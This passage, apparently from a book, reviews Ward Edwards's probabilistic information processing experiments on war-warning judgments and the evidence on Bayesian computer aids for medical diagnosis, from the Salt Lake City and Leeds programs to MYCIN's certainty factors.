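At first, Edwards planned to have people estimate how probable each report was under each hypothesis. Six of the experimenters tried this on the 777 news items they had written for the main experiment, but couldn't do it. One item described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag surrounded by candied flowers. Specifying candied edelweiss would have made the item less probable under every hypothesis, although the type of flower has no bearing on whether war is coming.

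Ratios avoid this problem. If one candied flower in ten is edelweiss, the extra detail divides the item's probability by ten both in war and in peace, so the ratio stays the same. Similarly, a temperature of exactly 38.4°C is much less probable than "a fever" under any diagnosis, but the two can have similar likelihood ratios.

Edwards's team taught the estimators to compare two hypotheses at a time. The estimators first asked whether an item of evidence was more likely under war or under peace, and then how many times more likely. They had to pretend that no other hypothesis existed. If Russian troops had crossed into the Middle East, for example, the estimators still had to ask whether this was more likely if Russia and China were about to attack North America or if peace were going to continue. They also had to ignore how likely the war itself was. Edwards reports that the estimators learned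 both points after a fair amount of talk and practice.

Professional analysts found the task harder. *Decision Theoretic Aids for Inference, Evaluation, and Decision Making* (Fischer, Edwards and Kelly, 1978) describes trials that Kelly and Peterson ran with intelligence analysts. The analysts were wary of numbers until they saw how poorly words conveyed probabilities. Two of them had co-written that a ceasefire "could be broken in the next week", but one had meant a 30% chance and the other 80%.

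Even then, the analysts struggled with likelihood ratios, partly because they had to judge how probable the evidence was given the hypothesis, as if the hypothesis had produced the evidence. Troops massing on a border may be a sign of a coming war, but they may also cause one by provoking incidents. Doctors have less of this trouble with symptoms, which a disease does produce, but they would have it with risk factors such as a long history of smoking, which helps to cause the disease.

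### The world of 1975

For the main experiment, Edwards's team wrote a 50-page history of an imaginary world up to 1975. It had six powers: North America, Russia, China, Japan, a loose European confederation and a United Arab Republic that stretched from the Atlantic to India. Subjects played duty officers in the basement of the Pentagon and weighed six hypotheses about the next 30 days:

- Russia and China attack North America.
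- Russia attacks Europe.
- Russia attacks the United Arab Republic.
- China attacks Japan.
- Some other major conflict breaks out.
- Peace continues.

The news came from missile-warning radar, spies and diplomats, and photographic satellites. In one item, a study of parachute factories and military boot shops suggested that Soviet paratroop units had grown by about 20% in eight months. Edwards wanted weak evidence like this because any decent system should do well with good evidence. Early tests also included radar reports of probable missiles, but these disrupted the simulation because people who had just seen a report of a missile heading for New York couldn't accept that the next item didn't include news of the city's destruction.

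The team arranged the items into 18 scenarios of 60 items each. They meant six scenarios to favor one hypothesis strongly, six to favor one mildly and six to favor none. But they made the scenarios too ambiguous, and most of the "mild" ones favored none either.

Edwards trained his own experts, because he would not have known what real experts knew. He recruited 75 male students with good grades and taught them about the imaginary world for about ten hours. He then gave them the hardest two-hour exam his team could devise and kept the top 36. He assigned ten to PIP, ten each to the rival systems POP and PEP, and six to a third rival, PUP. Two of the PIP subjects later left. Each subject trained for about six more hours on his assigned system, then worked through the scenarios alone.

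| System | What the subject gave after each item | Who combined the evidence | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP | Five likelihood ratios | Computer | Levers on logarithmic scales |
| POP | Five posterior odds | Subject | The same levers |
| PEP | Five insurance prices | Subject | Paper |
| PUP | Five probabilities | Subject | Paper |

In every system, the five numbers compared each kind of war with peace, and each scenario began with odds of 5:1 in favor of peace.

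The POP subjects left their levers in place after each item and moved them up or down from there when the next one arrived. The team taught them that evidence strong enough to move the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 would also move them from 100:1 to 200:1, which is the same distance on a logarithmic scale. This gave the subjects a good deal of help with the multiplication and made POP hard to beat.

Edwards meant PEP to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the data and decides what to do. He asked the PEP subjects to imagine that a war would cost them 100 units and to name a fair price for insurance against it. A price of 30 implies a 30% probability of war. The PUP subjects, whom Edwards added almost as an afterthought, stated the probability of war directly.

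### What the four systems concluded

The systems largely agreed about which wars the evidence favored, with a correlation of at least 0.85 between PIP's final odds and each rival's. They differed in how much the evidence changed their odds. Edwards measured this by plotting the logarithm of each rival's final odds against the logarithm of PIP's and fitting a line. A slope of 1 would mean that the rival responded as strongly as PIP. POP's slope was 0.422, so when PIP's odds of war were ten times higher, POP's were only about 2.6 times higher.

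| System | Slope against PIP | PIP's response as a multiple of this system's | Odds of war when PIP gave 99:1 | Odds of war when PIP gave 1:99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP | 0.422 | 2.4 | 4.0:1 | 1:11.9 |
| PUP | 0.388 | 2.6 | 4.6:1 | 1:7.7 |
| PEP | 0.273 | 3.7 | 1.9:1 | 1:6.6 |

When PIP gave a 99% chance of war, the corresponding figures were 80% for POP, 82% for PUP and 66% for PEP. PUP's figure was higher than POP's, despite PUP's lower slope, because POP's estimates leaned more toward peace. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968), the published account of the experiment, gives odds of 4.5:1 for the next best system.

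Edwards gives inconsistent figures for PIP's advantage over PEP. He puts it at four times in the abstract and five times in the introduction, and later calls PIP "close to 400 percent more efficient". The fitted slope gives 3.7 times, or about 270% more. Even that may be too high, because imperfect agreement between two sets of odds also lowers a fitted slope. Predicting PIP's odds from those of the other systems gives ratios of about 1.9 for POP, 2.0 for PUP and 2.7 for PEP. PIP still responded more strongly than any of them, and by far more than the 10% or 20% the experimenters had hoped for.

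PIP is best compared with POP, because both groups used the same levers. PEP and PUP differed from PIP in the response scale as well as in who combined the evidence. PEP and PUP also had different scores, although only the wording of their tasks differed. PEP's low score may therefore partly reflect the awkwardness of pricing insurance, and it is an unreliable guide to how commanders worked.

Most of the difference came from a small share of the judgments. Each subject made 5,400, and the average PIP subject judged the evidence nearly worthless in about 90% of them, giving ratios between 1.1:1 and 1:1.1. But he gave a ratio stronger than 2:1, for or against war, about 105 times, while the average POP subject changed his odds by that much only 16 times.

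PIP's odds also leaned toward peace. In scenarios that left POP at its starting odds of 1:5 for war, PIP finished at about 1:12. A difference of only 1.5% per item, compounded over 60 items, is enough to produce this gap. Edwards could not tell whether PIP, POP or both were biased.

### Should the estimators see the running odds?

The POP subjects could see the current odds throughout, while the PIP subjects saw only what their latest ratios alone implied. In his diagram of PIP, Edwards had put a question mark beside the link from the display back to the estimators. If the estimators could see the running odds, they might adjust their ratios until the display showed what they already believed, and so go back to combining the evidence in their heads.

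A second experiment tested this with 11 of the original subjects. All now estimated likelihood ratios, but six saw the running odds and five did not. The slope was 0.647, so a tenfold increase in the odds of the group without the display corresponded to only about a 4.4-fold increase in the group with it. Seeing the running odds moved PIP's results part of the way toward POP's.

The groups were small, though, and people within them differed widely. Each person made 2,700 judgments. One subject without the display treated about 60 of them as meaningful evidence, and another treated about 470 that way. An erratic subject in the group with the display gave most of that group's large ratios, and Edwards points out that leaving him out would have widened the gap between the groups. Fischer and colleagues cite better support from Goodman, who reanalyzed five studies in 1973 and concluded that people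 make less extreme judgments when they see what those judgments imply. Goodman thought this was probably the strongest influence on how extreme the judgments were.

Edwards recommended hiding the running odds but expected the rule to be hard to enforce. Kelly and Peterson thought the rule was unreasonable for working analysts, who could hardly accept responsibility for a prediction they had not seen. The same conflict would arise in a hospital if the doctor who estimated the ratios was also responsible for the diagnosis.

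### More extreme or more accurate?

PIP's odds were more extreme than its rivals', but nobody could check whether they were more accurate. PIP's 99:1 would be right if war followed in 99 of 100 such cases, and POP's 4:1 if it followed in 80. The scenarios ended in April 1975, with no later events to check the odds against.

In 1965, Edwards had proposed an artificial world with known probabilities built into it, which could have settled the matter. The artificial world of 1975 had no such probabilities, because he also wanted news that no statistical model could have produced. The scenario writers had a hypothesis in mind for each strong scenario, and the evidence favored it every time. Edwards still refused to count these hypotheses as the truth. Everyone can agree on how a bag of poker chips produces a sample, but the connection between political news and a hypothesis might exist only in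 the minds of the writers and of people who share their opinions.

Edwards proposed a different standard. Among systems that end up favoring the same diagnosis, the best is the one that needs the least information to get there, provided it reverses itself just as easily when the evidence changes direction. This standard too readily rewards systems for giving extreme odds. If the computer in PIP, his probabilistic information processing system, squared every likelihood ratio before multiplying, it would need only half as much evidence to reach any given odds and would reverse itself just as quickly. PIP would then count as twice as efficient, even though no one had learned more from the evidence.

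PIP's odds may also have been too extreme. The evidence was weak by design, and Edwards had found in 1965 that people revise too much when each item is very ambiguous. Augenblick and colleagues later found the same with single cards. The size of the estimates also depended partly on the experimenters' own view of how strong the news was as evidence. During training, they discussed practice items with the subjects and argued that particular ratios should be higher or lower. They also told the PIP group that a ratio as large as 2:1 was rare.

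Edwards acknowledged in 1966 that the experiment could not show how PIP compared with ideal performance. For that comparison, he relied on Phillips's study of newspaper editors, which used pairs of letters with known likelihood ratios. Edwards called PIP "far superior" to the editors' own odds and roughly comparable to the correct calculation.

That reading is too favorable, because it depends on Phillips's correction for the editors' bias toward word beginnings. He measured the bias by comparing the editors' estimates with the true ratios, which users of a real PIP would not have. They would first need to test their estimators on cases with known answers. Hospitals can do this with old records more easily than intelligence agencies can.

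Other studies with known answers gave mixed results. Fischer and colleagues thought the strongest support for PIP came from Wheeler's 1972 thesis, in which subjects judged which of two overlapping distributions had produced a set of data. The odds they estimated themselves were very conservative, but the odds calculated from their separate ratios were nearly correct over a wide range. In an earlier study by Kaplan and Newman, subjects saw where bombs had landed and judged which target the enemy was aiming at. PIP generally gave the true target a probability 0.2 to 0.3 higher than unaided subjects did, but it did slightly worse than them in a more complicated version of the task.

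For *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965) ran a simulated threat-warning center at Ohio State University in which one hypothesis was correct. The computer combined human estimates using a modified form of Bayes's theorem, and it ranked the correct hypothesis first significantly more often than people did. Edwards had stressed greater certainty as the benefit, but the computer did not give the correct hypothesis a significantly higher probability overall than people did. People's own estimates were often too high for the evidence.

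Fischer, Edwards and a third author conceded in 1978 that the experiment set in 1975 could not show whether PIP's odds were better than intuitive ones.

### Unrelated news and overlapping evidence

Edwards thought the least realistic feature of his experiment was that the news items did not form a continuous story. The writers had tried to make every item fit before or after any other, so that the items would be conditionally independent. Subjects found this unnatural until the team reminded them that successive items on a news wire are usually unrelated too.

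He admitted that unrelated items might suit PIP especially well, since PIP handles each one separately. But he replied that simulations at Ohio State suggested PIP would still do better when the items formed a connected story, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

In a later experiment by Domas and Peterson (1972), which Fischer and colleagues describe, PIP did better than intuition when the items of evidence were independent. When the items overlapped, PIP's probabilities were excessive and intuition did better. Intuition also beat a version of PIP in which people judged each item in light of the earlier ones, which should in principle have corrected for the overlap. Weather forecasting, where much of the data overlaps, gave a similar result.

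Schum and colleagues at Ohio State tried a compromise in 1969. People grouped overlapping items into bundles and estimated one ratio for each bundle, and the computer multiplied the ratios. In the appendicitis example, guarding and rigidity would form one bundle with a ratio of 2.5. This did no better than unaided judgment with six items, but substantially better with more. The experimenters had told the subjects where to look for overlap, though, and a doctor or analyst would have to find it without help.

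Overlap can also build up as conclusions pass through an organization. Edwards (1971) gives an example in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*. A photo interpreter thinks a blob is a tank, an analyst reports that the enemy is moving tanks to a particular place, and a more senior analyst concludes that an attack is imminent. Edwards expected the conclusions at the top of such a chain to be overconfident, partly because people in the chain neglect conditional dependence.

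### The catch-all hypothesis

The hypothesis "some other major conflict" caused a less obvious problem. It covered three possibilities that the subjects never heard about: a war between Russia and China, a revolution in Europe and a European attack on the United Arab Republic. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence under a catch-all hypothesis depends on which possibility within it currently looks most likely, and that changes as more evidence comes in.

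Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catch-all covers only two wars, A and B, which are equally likely at first. A certain kind of news is four times as probable under A as under peace, and equally probable under B and under peace. The first such item has a ratio of 2.5 for the catch-all, the average of 4 and 1. It also makes A four times as likely as B, so the ratio for a second such item is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1, or 3.4. The correct combined ratio is 2.5 × 3.4, or 8.5, but an estimator who gave 2.5 both times would get only 6.25.

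Two items can thus be conditionally independent under each specific war and still be dependent under the catch-all. Edwards's team explained to the PIP subjects that the current probabilities inside the catch-all mattered. He reports that this took a lot of explaining, but they "seemed to catch on finally". It is hard to see how they could apply this well, since they didn't know which specific wars the catch-all covered and had otherwise been trained to ignore how likely the hypotheses were.

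For later work, Edwards suggested splitting the catch-all into specific hypotheses once it became probable, then going through the evidence again. The computer would therefore have to keep each item after using it, and PIP would lose one of the advantages he had claimed for it. A doctor whose list of diagnoses ends with "something else" would also need to keep the original findings, because their likelihood ratios have to be estimated again for any disease added to the list.

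By 1978, military analysts were trying out systems of this kind, and some were uncomfortable with such precise probabilities. Fischer and colleagues regretted that hardly anyone who used PIP outside the laboratory had compared its predictions with what happened. They named the medical research of Gustafson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin as the important exception.

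## How well did the first Bayesian aids work in hospitals?

Unlike Edwards's imaginary world, hospitals have a way to find out who was right. A surgeon who opens a chest or an abdomen can usually see what was wrong, and researchers can compare this with the doctor's and the computer's predictions. Several teams did so in the 1960s and 1970s, first for heart defects and later for abdominal pain.

### Heart defects in Salt Lake City

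In 1961, Warner, Toronto and colleagues described one of the first Bayesian diagnostic programs in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*. It covered congenital heart defects. A doctor examined the patient and marked a checklist of 50 items, including age, bluish skin, heart murmurs and ECG signs. The computer then applied Bayes's theorem to 33 possible diagnoses, including a normal heart, and printed each one with a probability above 1%.

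The calculation needed 1,650 numbers, one for each item in each diagnosis, as well as the prior probability of each diagnosis. Warner's team took these from published studies and from the records of 1,035 patients at their laboratory in Salt Lake City. Several defects made up only 0.1% of cases, so the records would have held about one patient with each. For rare defects like these, the team used medical judgment to estimate how often each item occurred, based on how the defect affects the circulation.

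The team found that absent findings matter as well as present ones. When the computer counted only the findings present in one adult patient, it gave a combined probability of 61% to the two forms of tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of defects that includes a hole between the lower chambers of the heart. When it also counted the absent findings, the probability of tetralogy fell to 11%, and the probability of a simple narrowing of the outlet to the lungs rose to 83%. Surgery confirmed the diagnosis of simple narrowing.

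Warner and colleagues also tried to avoid counting the same evidence twice. They left clubbed fingers off the checklist because these occur in the same patients as severe blueness. But they went too far in claiming that accurate observations and an accurate table would guarantee correct probabilities, because the remaining items must also be conditionally independent.

In the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) reported a larger test, in which three doctors made 202 assessments of 74 patients. Each doctor listed possible diagnoses with probabilities, and the computer did the same from that doctor's checklist. The test used a generous standard, counting a list as correct if it gave the true diagnosis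 a probability of at least 1%.

| Doctor | Assessments | Doctor's list correct | Computer's list correct | Doctor's average probability for the true diagnosis | Computer's average probability for the true diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pediatric cardiologist | 56 | 95% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% | 93% | 63% | 67% |
| Trainee in internal medicine | 74 | 76% | 88% | 48% | 50% |

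The computer helped most with the trainee's cases, where it listed the true diagnosis more often than the trainee did. But it gave the true diagnosis an average probability of only 50% when it worked from the trainee's observations, compared with 73% when it worked from the cardiologist's. The doctors did not all assess the same number of patients, so the mix of cases may explain some of this difference. Toronto and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the trainee's mistakes in recognizing signs, which the computer's calculations could not correct.

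The priors also caused errors. The table gave a normal heart a prior probability of 10%, based on 452 earlier patients, but 32% of the 128 assessments that the team checked for this were of normal hearts. The program's starting odds for a normal heart were therefore about four times too low. Its average final probability was 24%, so the findings had corrected most of the error. A year later, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964), in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease*, rated the program as accurate as an experienced specialist.

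### Estimates in place of records

Few hospitals had a thousand usable records for one group of diseases. In *Subjective probabilities in medical diagnosis*, Gustafson, Edwards and colleagues (1969) argued that this shortage was why computer diagnosis had had little effect on medical practice. They proposed that physicians estimate the probabilities rather than calculate them from records. Edwards and Phillips, who were both coauthors, brought this idea to medicine from their work on military intelligence.

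PIP's experts judged each report as it arrived, whereas this approach used estimates that apply to every patient, such as how often vomiting occurs in appendicitis. A hospital can collect these once and reuse them. An expert who gives them in advance can't adjust them to suit an opinion about a particular patient. But the expert has to recall frequencies, and people are often poor at judging how common things are.

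*Initial Evaluation of a Subjective Bayesian Diagnostic System* (Gustafson, Kestly and colleagues, 1971) compared three diagnostic programs on 200 patients with underactive, normal or overactive thyroid glands. One program used physicians' estimates, and the other two used recorded frequencies. Of those two, one used a single set of frequencies, while the other used separate sets for patients with a suspected underactive gland and those with a suspected overactive one.

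The separate sets make sense because doctors send healthy people for thyroid tests for opposite reasons. Some are tired and gaining weight, while others are nervous and losing it. "Normal" is therefore a mixture, like Edwards's catch-all hypothesis, and how often a symptom appears in it depends on which people the hospital counts together. Someone still has to decide how to group them, even when the frequencies come from records.

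The most direct comparison of patient records with clinicians' estimates for abdominal pain came from Leeds, England, where the surgeon Tim de Dombal led the development of a Bayesian program. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians*, tested two versions of the program on 472 patients. One used frequencies from 600 earlier patients, and the other used estimates from six clinicians. With the estimates, the program often did worse than unaided clinicians, especially on the less common disorders. Hasman's 1999 commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, describes the loss of performance as significant and reports the conclusion that hospitals still needed large surveys of real patients.

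This is a problem for Edwards's argument. Both versions combined the evidence in the same way, so the difference must have come from the numbers they were given. If clinicians' main weakness were combining evidence, a computer that multiplied their estimates should have beaten them. Instead, the diagnoses they made by looking at the patient were often more accurate than those the computer made from their estimates.

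The experiment was still not a full test of PIP. The clinicians estimated probabilities, but Edwards had switched to likelihood ratios because his team found probabilities so hard to judge. The doctors who examined the patients could also use information not on the form, such as how ill someone looked.

Doctors' estimates of symptom frequency were probably better suited to thyroid disease than to abdominal pain. A thyroid specialist chooses among three diagnoses, two of which tend to produce opposite symptoms, and sees all three regularly. The Leeds program had to distinguish seven causes of abdominal pain, some of them uncommon. Of 304 patients who came to one surgical unit in 1971, only four had diverticular disease (inflamed pouches in the bowel) and seven had a perforated ulcer. A surgeon who sees a disease a few times a year has little basis for estimating how often it causes each symptom.

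### What the Leeds trial compared

Those 304 patients took part in the best-known trial of the Leeds program, which used recorded frequencies. They came to the Leeds General Infirmary as emergencies in 1971, with pain that had begun within the previous week. A registrar, a surgeon midway through training, examined each patient, and the research team entered the registrar's findings into the computer. The doctors treating the patient did not see the computer's diagnosis. The team later compared every diagnosis with the final one, which usually came from an operation.

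| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon, the most junior doctor (266 patients) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer's most probable diagnosis | 91.8% |

The "senior" doctor was often the registrar, since senior registrars and consultants saw patients only occasionally. When they did, it could be hours after the computer had received its data, which favored the doctors because the signs had sometimes become clearer by then.

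The computer could choose only from a list of six diseases and non-specific abdominal pain. Eight patients needed surgery for a condition not on the list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, so the computer could not have diagnosed them. For two more patients, the doctors couldn't agree on the findings to enter. The researchers counted all ten as failures, along with 15 ordinary errors. Leaving the ten out would have raised the computer's accuracy to 94.9%, but a hospital can't know in advance which patients have a disease on the list.

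Much of the computer's advantage came from distinguishing appendicitis from non-specific pain. It correctly diagnosed 84 of 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior doctors. It misdiagnosed six cases of non-specific pain as appendicitis, compared with 27 for the doctors.

Sensible caution may explain some of those 27. In the earlier example, operating did 10 units of harm whether or not the patient had appendicitis, and waiting did 40 if the patient had it, so the surgeon should operate whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 25%. If the probability were 40%, the computer would give non-specific pain as the more likely diagnosis, but a surgeon about to operate might well write down "appendicitis". But caution can't explain the whole difference, because the doctors also missed more cases of appendicitis than the computer did.

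The final diagnoses were not perfect either. Nearly half the patients were diagnosed with non-specific pain, and many of them recovered and went home. A mild case of appendicitis that settled without surgery would have counted as non-specific pain.

The trial came close to the test that Edwards had been unable to run. The registrar and the computer worked from the same recorded findings, and someone could check their answers. But the computer also had counts from hundreds of earlier patients, while the registrar had only training and memory. The computer's advantage could have come from combining the findings better, from having better likelihoods, or from both. Leaper and colleagues' results suggest that much of it came from the likelihoods.

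### When doctors could see the output

In Hasman's summary, de Dombal wanted computer systems to make up for human weaknesses instead of competing with human strengths. He did not intend them to replace the surgeon. With such a system, the accuracy of the doctor using it matters more than the accuracy of the program alone.

Doctors improved markedly as the trial of the Leeds program went on. After 552 patients, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported that the computer was 91.5% accurate and the senior doctors 81.2%. The share of inflamed appendices that had burst by the time a surgeon removed them fell from 36% before the trial to 4% during it. Unnecessary operations also became much less common. After the trial ended in August 1972, both rates moved back toward their old levels.

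A 1975 study of a simplified desktop version found the same pattern. Doctors' accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while they received the computer's results, then fell back toward the earlier level when the results stopped. The doctors had lost the improvement rather than skills they had before the computer arrived.

These reversals are good evidence that the trials caused the improvement, because a general advance in surgery would not have disappeared when a trial ended, but they don't show which part of the trial was responsible. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that doctors benefited not only from the computer's advice but also from constant feedback on their diagnoses and the discipline of preparing data for a computer.

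### The eight-hospital study

A much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986), tested the program at eight hospitals across England. It followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors, comparing the 4,075 patients from before the program's introduction with the 12,662 from afterward. The program ran on small computers such as the Apple IIe and drew on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

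| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a condition needing emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Inflamed appendix burst before removal | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

All of these differences except the one in deaths were too large to be plausibly due to chance. The accuracies were lower than in the 1971 trial partly because the first doctor was now a junior who saw the patient soon after arrival.

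The scoring also affected the size of the improvement, because the researchers counted a missing diagnosis as a wrong one. The share of patients for whom the first doctor gave no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. If two-thirds of the extra diagnoses were right, they would account for about 8 points of the 20-point rise in accuracy. The extra diagnoses are a benefit if they lead to better treatment, but doctors don't need Bayes's theorem to record a diagnosis more often.

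### Was it the form, the feedback or the computer?

Doctors in these studies recorded their findings on a structured form with the same questions for every patient. Hasman thinks the form by itself improved diagnosis, probably because doctors collected more of the relevant evidence. At four of the eight hospitals, Adams and colleagues tried to measure the form's contribution by dividing 112 doctors into groups that received different kinds of help.

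| Help given to the first doctor | Diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| None (before the study) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and feedback on performance | 68% or higher at every hospital |

The form added 11 points and the computer a further 8. In terms of Edwards's list of tasks, more of this gain came from collecting the evidence better than from having a machine combine it. Some of the 8 points may not be due to the machine's calculations, since doctors may take more care over a diagnosis when they expect a computer to check it.

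Results from other hospitals give conflicting evidence about whether the computer itself helped. At one Scottish hospital, diagnostic accuracy rose from 55% to 77% even though the computer's results arrived too late to help much, which suggests that the forms and the regular review of cases were responsible. Elsewhere, rates of burst appendices and unnecessary operations moved back toward their old levels when the computer was unavailable, even though doctors were still filling in the forms.

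Another weakness of before-and-after comparisons is that anything else that changed at the same time can affect the result. Adams and colleagues checked that the two groups of patients were similar in age, sex and diagnosis. They also acknowledged that people may work better when they know someone is studying them, but argued that introducing the different kinds of help in stages had corrected for this at four of the hospitals.

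Randomization deals with this problem more reliably. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) found only one eligible randomized trial of how such tools affected patients. The trial covered 5,193 patients and allocated doctors to four groups, three with some form of decision support and one without. Doctors without support admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, compared with 34.2% to 38.5% in the other groups. Their diagnostic sensitivity was 28.4%, compared with 42.4% to 47.9% for doctors with support. Specificity was about 96% in every group.

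The difference in admissions was statistically significant, but the difference in diagnostic accuracy was not. Because the trial randomized doctors instead of patients, its 5,193 patients provided much less independent information than they would have if randomized individually. The trial also found no clear difference in burst appendices or unnecessary operations, both of which had fallen sharply in the earlier studies. The randomized evidence therefore supports the claim that decision support helped doctors send more people home, which is a smaller claim than the before-and-after studies support.

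### Results away from Leeds

The strongest criticism came from Graham Sutton, who had worked with the program in Scotland. Sutton's review of the trials, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), listed poor design, bias, selective reporting and "statistical naivety" among their faults. Sutton accepted that patients had done better after the system arrived, but credited much of the improvement to the structured forms and some to feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on those.

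In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested the computer's own diagnoses on 6,962 cases from three Scottish hospitals. The original program was right in 48% to 59% of cases, an amended version in 56% to 62%, and doctors in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes's theorem had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

That test had its own weaknesses, since the original program had no categories for gynecological or urinary causes of pain and the study left out cases without a definite diagnosis. The conclusion also goes further than the accuracy figures support. A program can help a doctor even if it is wrong more often, as long as it is right in some of the cases the doctor gets wrong and the doctor can tell when to trust it. In the eight-hospital study, the program's leading diagnosis was right in only 68.2% of the cases where doctors used it,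 yet the doctors with the form and the computer did better than those with the form alone.

Like Sutton, others found that the program did much worse outside Leeds. In an emergency department with 1,196 patients, the program and the doctors were both about 65% accurate. In a small Norwegian study, a slightly modified version was right in 53% of cases and the doctors in 65%. In that study, 18% of the patients fell outside the program's categories, compared with 3% in Leeds.

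One reason is that the priors differ between hospitals. In the 1971 trial, 49% of the patients on the surgical wards had non-specific pain. In the later study, about 64% had it at the three hospitals where patients came through the emergency department. That raises the prior odds of non-specific pain from about 1:1 to 1.8:1, and a program still using the old odds will diagnose serious disease too often.

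The likelihoods can also change. Hasman reports that doctors at different hospitals interpreted the same terms differently. If one surgeon records "guarding" for a slight tightening of the muscles and another only for a marked tightening, the sign has a different likelihood ratio in each surgeon's notes. The Leeds team had dropped or redefined items on which their own doctors disagreed, but doctors elsewhere needed training before they could use the definitions safely.

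Liu and colleagues measured how much such differences mattered across the published studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is a test's positive likelihood ratio divided by its negative one. The ratio was about eight times higher when researchers tested a tool where it was developed than when they tested it at an independent hospital. An eightfold drop would lower a tool's sensitivity and specificity from 90% each to about 76% each. The ratio was also three times higher when developers evaluated their own tool than when outsiders did.

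Data from Edinburgh suggest that the poor results elsewhere were not caused by Bayes's theorem. CLRC, a machine-learning research center at Royal Holloway, University of London, worked with the city's Western General Hospital to analyze data on 6,387 patients with abdominal pain. A simple Bayesian program, which wrongly assumed that symptoms are independent, was right in 74% of cases, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. Gammerman and Thatcher's more elaborate method, which does not make that assumption, was right in only 65%. It needed much more data, and even several thousand patients may provide too few examples of many combinations of symptoms.

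### Why few hospitals kept using it

The Leeds system never came into wide use. Hasman attributes this largely to the time it took. The desktop version took about five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients. In the study by Adams and colleagues, doctors obtained the computer's results in only 75% of the cases where the researchers encouraged them to, even with project staff to help at some hospitals. Almost a third of the users who answered a survey said the system took too long when they were busy.

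Hospitals could also use a paper checklist, which was cheaper and, under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than a computer-based tool. The checklist could not combine a patient's findings, but it provided much of the benefit of collecting them properly.

Hasman doubts that a faster machine would have been enough, because doctors rarely feel they need a second opinion. In a Dutch study of a system that advised on fractures, trainee doctors were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses before they consulted it, but fewer than 60% of those diagnoses were correct.

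## Why did later systems leave the final judgement to the doctor?

In the early 1970s, many researchers turned away from Bayesian programs like those in Leeds and Salt Lake City. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, recall that Gorry, who had built such programs himself, rejected them around this time, and that the first "expert systems" appeared. Expert systems apply knowledge supplied by specialists, often as if–then rules. According to *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992), critics noted that the Bayesian programs had covered only small groups of diseases, and expected the errors from assuming independence to become unacceptable as the programs grew.

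Expert systems also had to combine uncertain evidence, so their designers needed another way to do it.

### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on diagnosing and treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and later about 500. The specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", so most rules needed a number for how strongly the evidence supported the conclusion.

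The MYCIN team first planned to use probabilities and Bayes's theorem, as Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) explain in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. They settled on the certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much a finding should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. This required only one number per rule and no prior probabilities. The team argued that when many organisms could be causing an infection, the prior for each is small anyway. In 1976 Shortliffe proposed adding priors, but the team never did, mainly because MYCIN was already performing well. Some also preferred to ask experts for one number rather than use a sounder method that required two or more.

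When two rules with positive factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as follows:

combined factor = x + y × (1 − x)

Heckerman later showed that MYCIN's formula multiplies likelihood ratios in another form. For evidence in favor of a conclusion, a ratio L corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/L. The three findings in the appendicitis example had ratios of 3, 2 and 2.5, which become factors of 0.67, 0.5 and 0.6. The formula combines them into 0.93, the factor for a ratio of 15. The designers had therefore kept the independence assumption that critics disliked in the Bayesian programs and dropped only the prior. As a result, the factor would be 0.93 whether the patient's starting probability was 20% or 0.1%. If the findings were independent, the correct probabilities would be 79% and 1.5%.

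Heckerman and colleagues give an example of how rules that ignore other evidence can mislead. Peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, makes appendicitis more likely. If the patient also has vaginal bleeding, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy becomes a likely cause of the peritonitis, and appendicitis becomes less likely. A rule linking peritonitis to appendicitis would still add the same support as before.

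Certainty factors also mixed the strength of evidence with the harm of being wrong. One MYCIN rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Edwards had kept these two judgments apart so that a machine could combine them by a known rule, but in MYCIN a specialist combined them when choosing the certainty factor.

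### INTERNIST-I and its points

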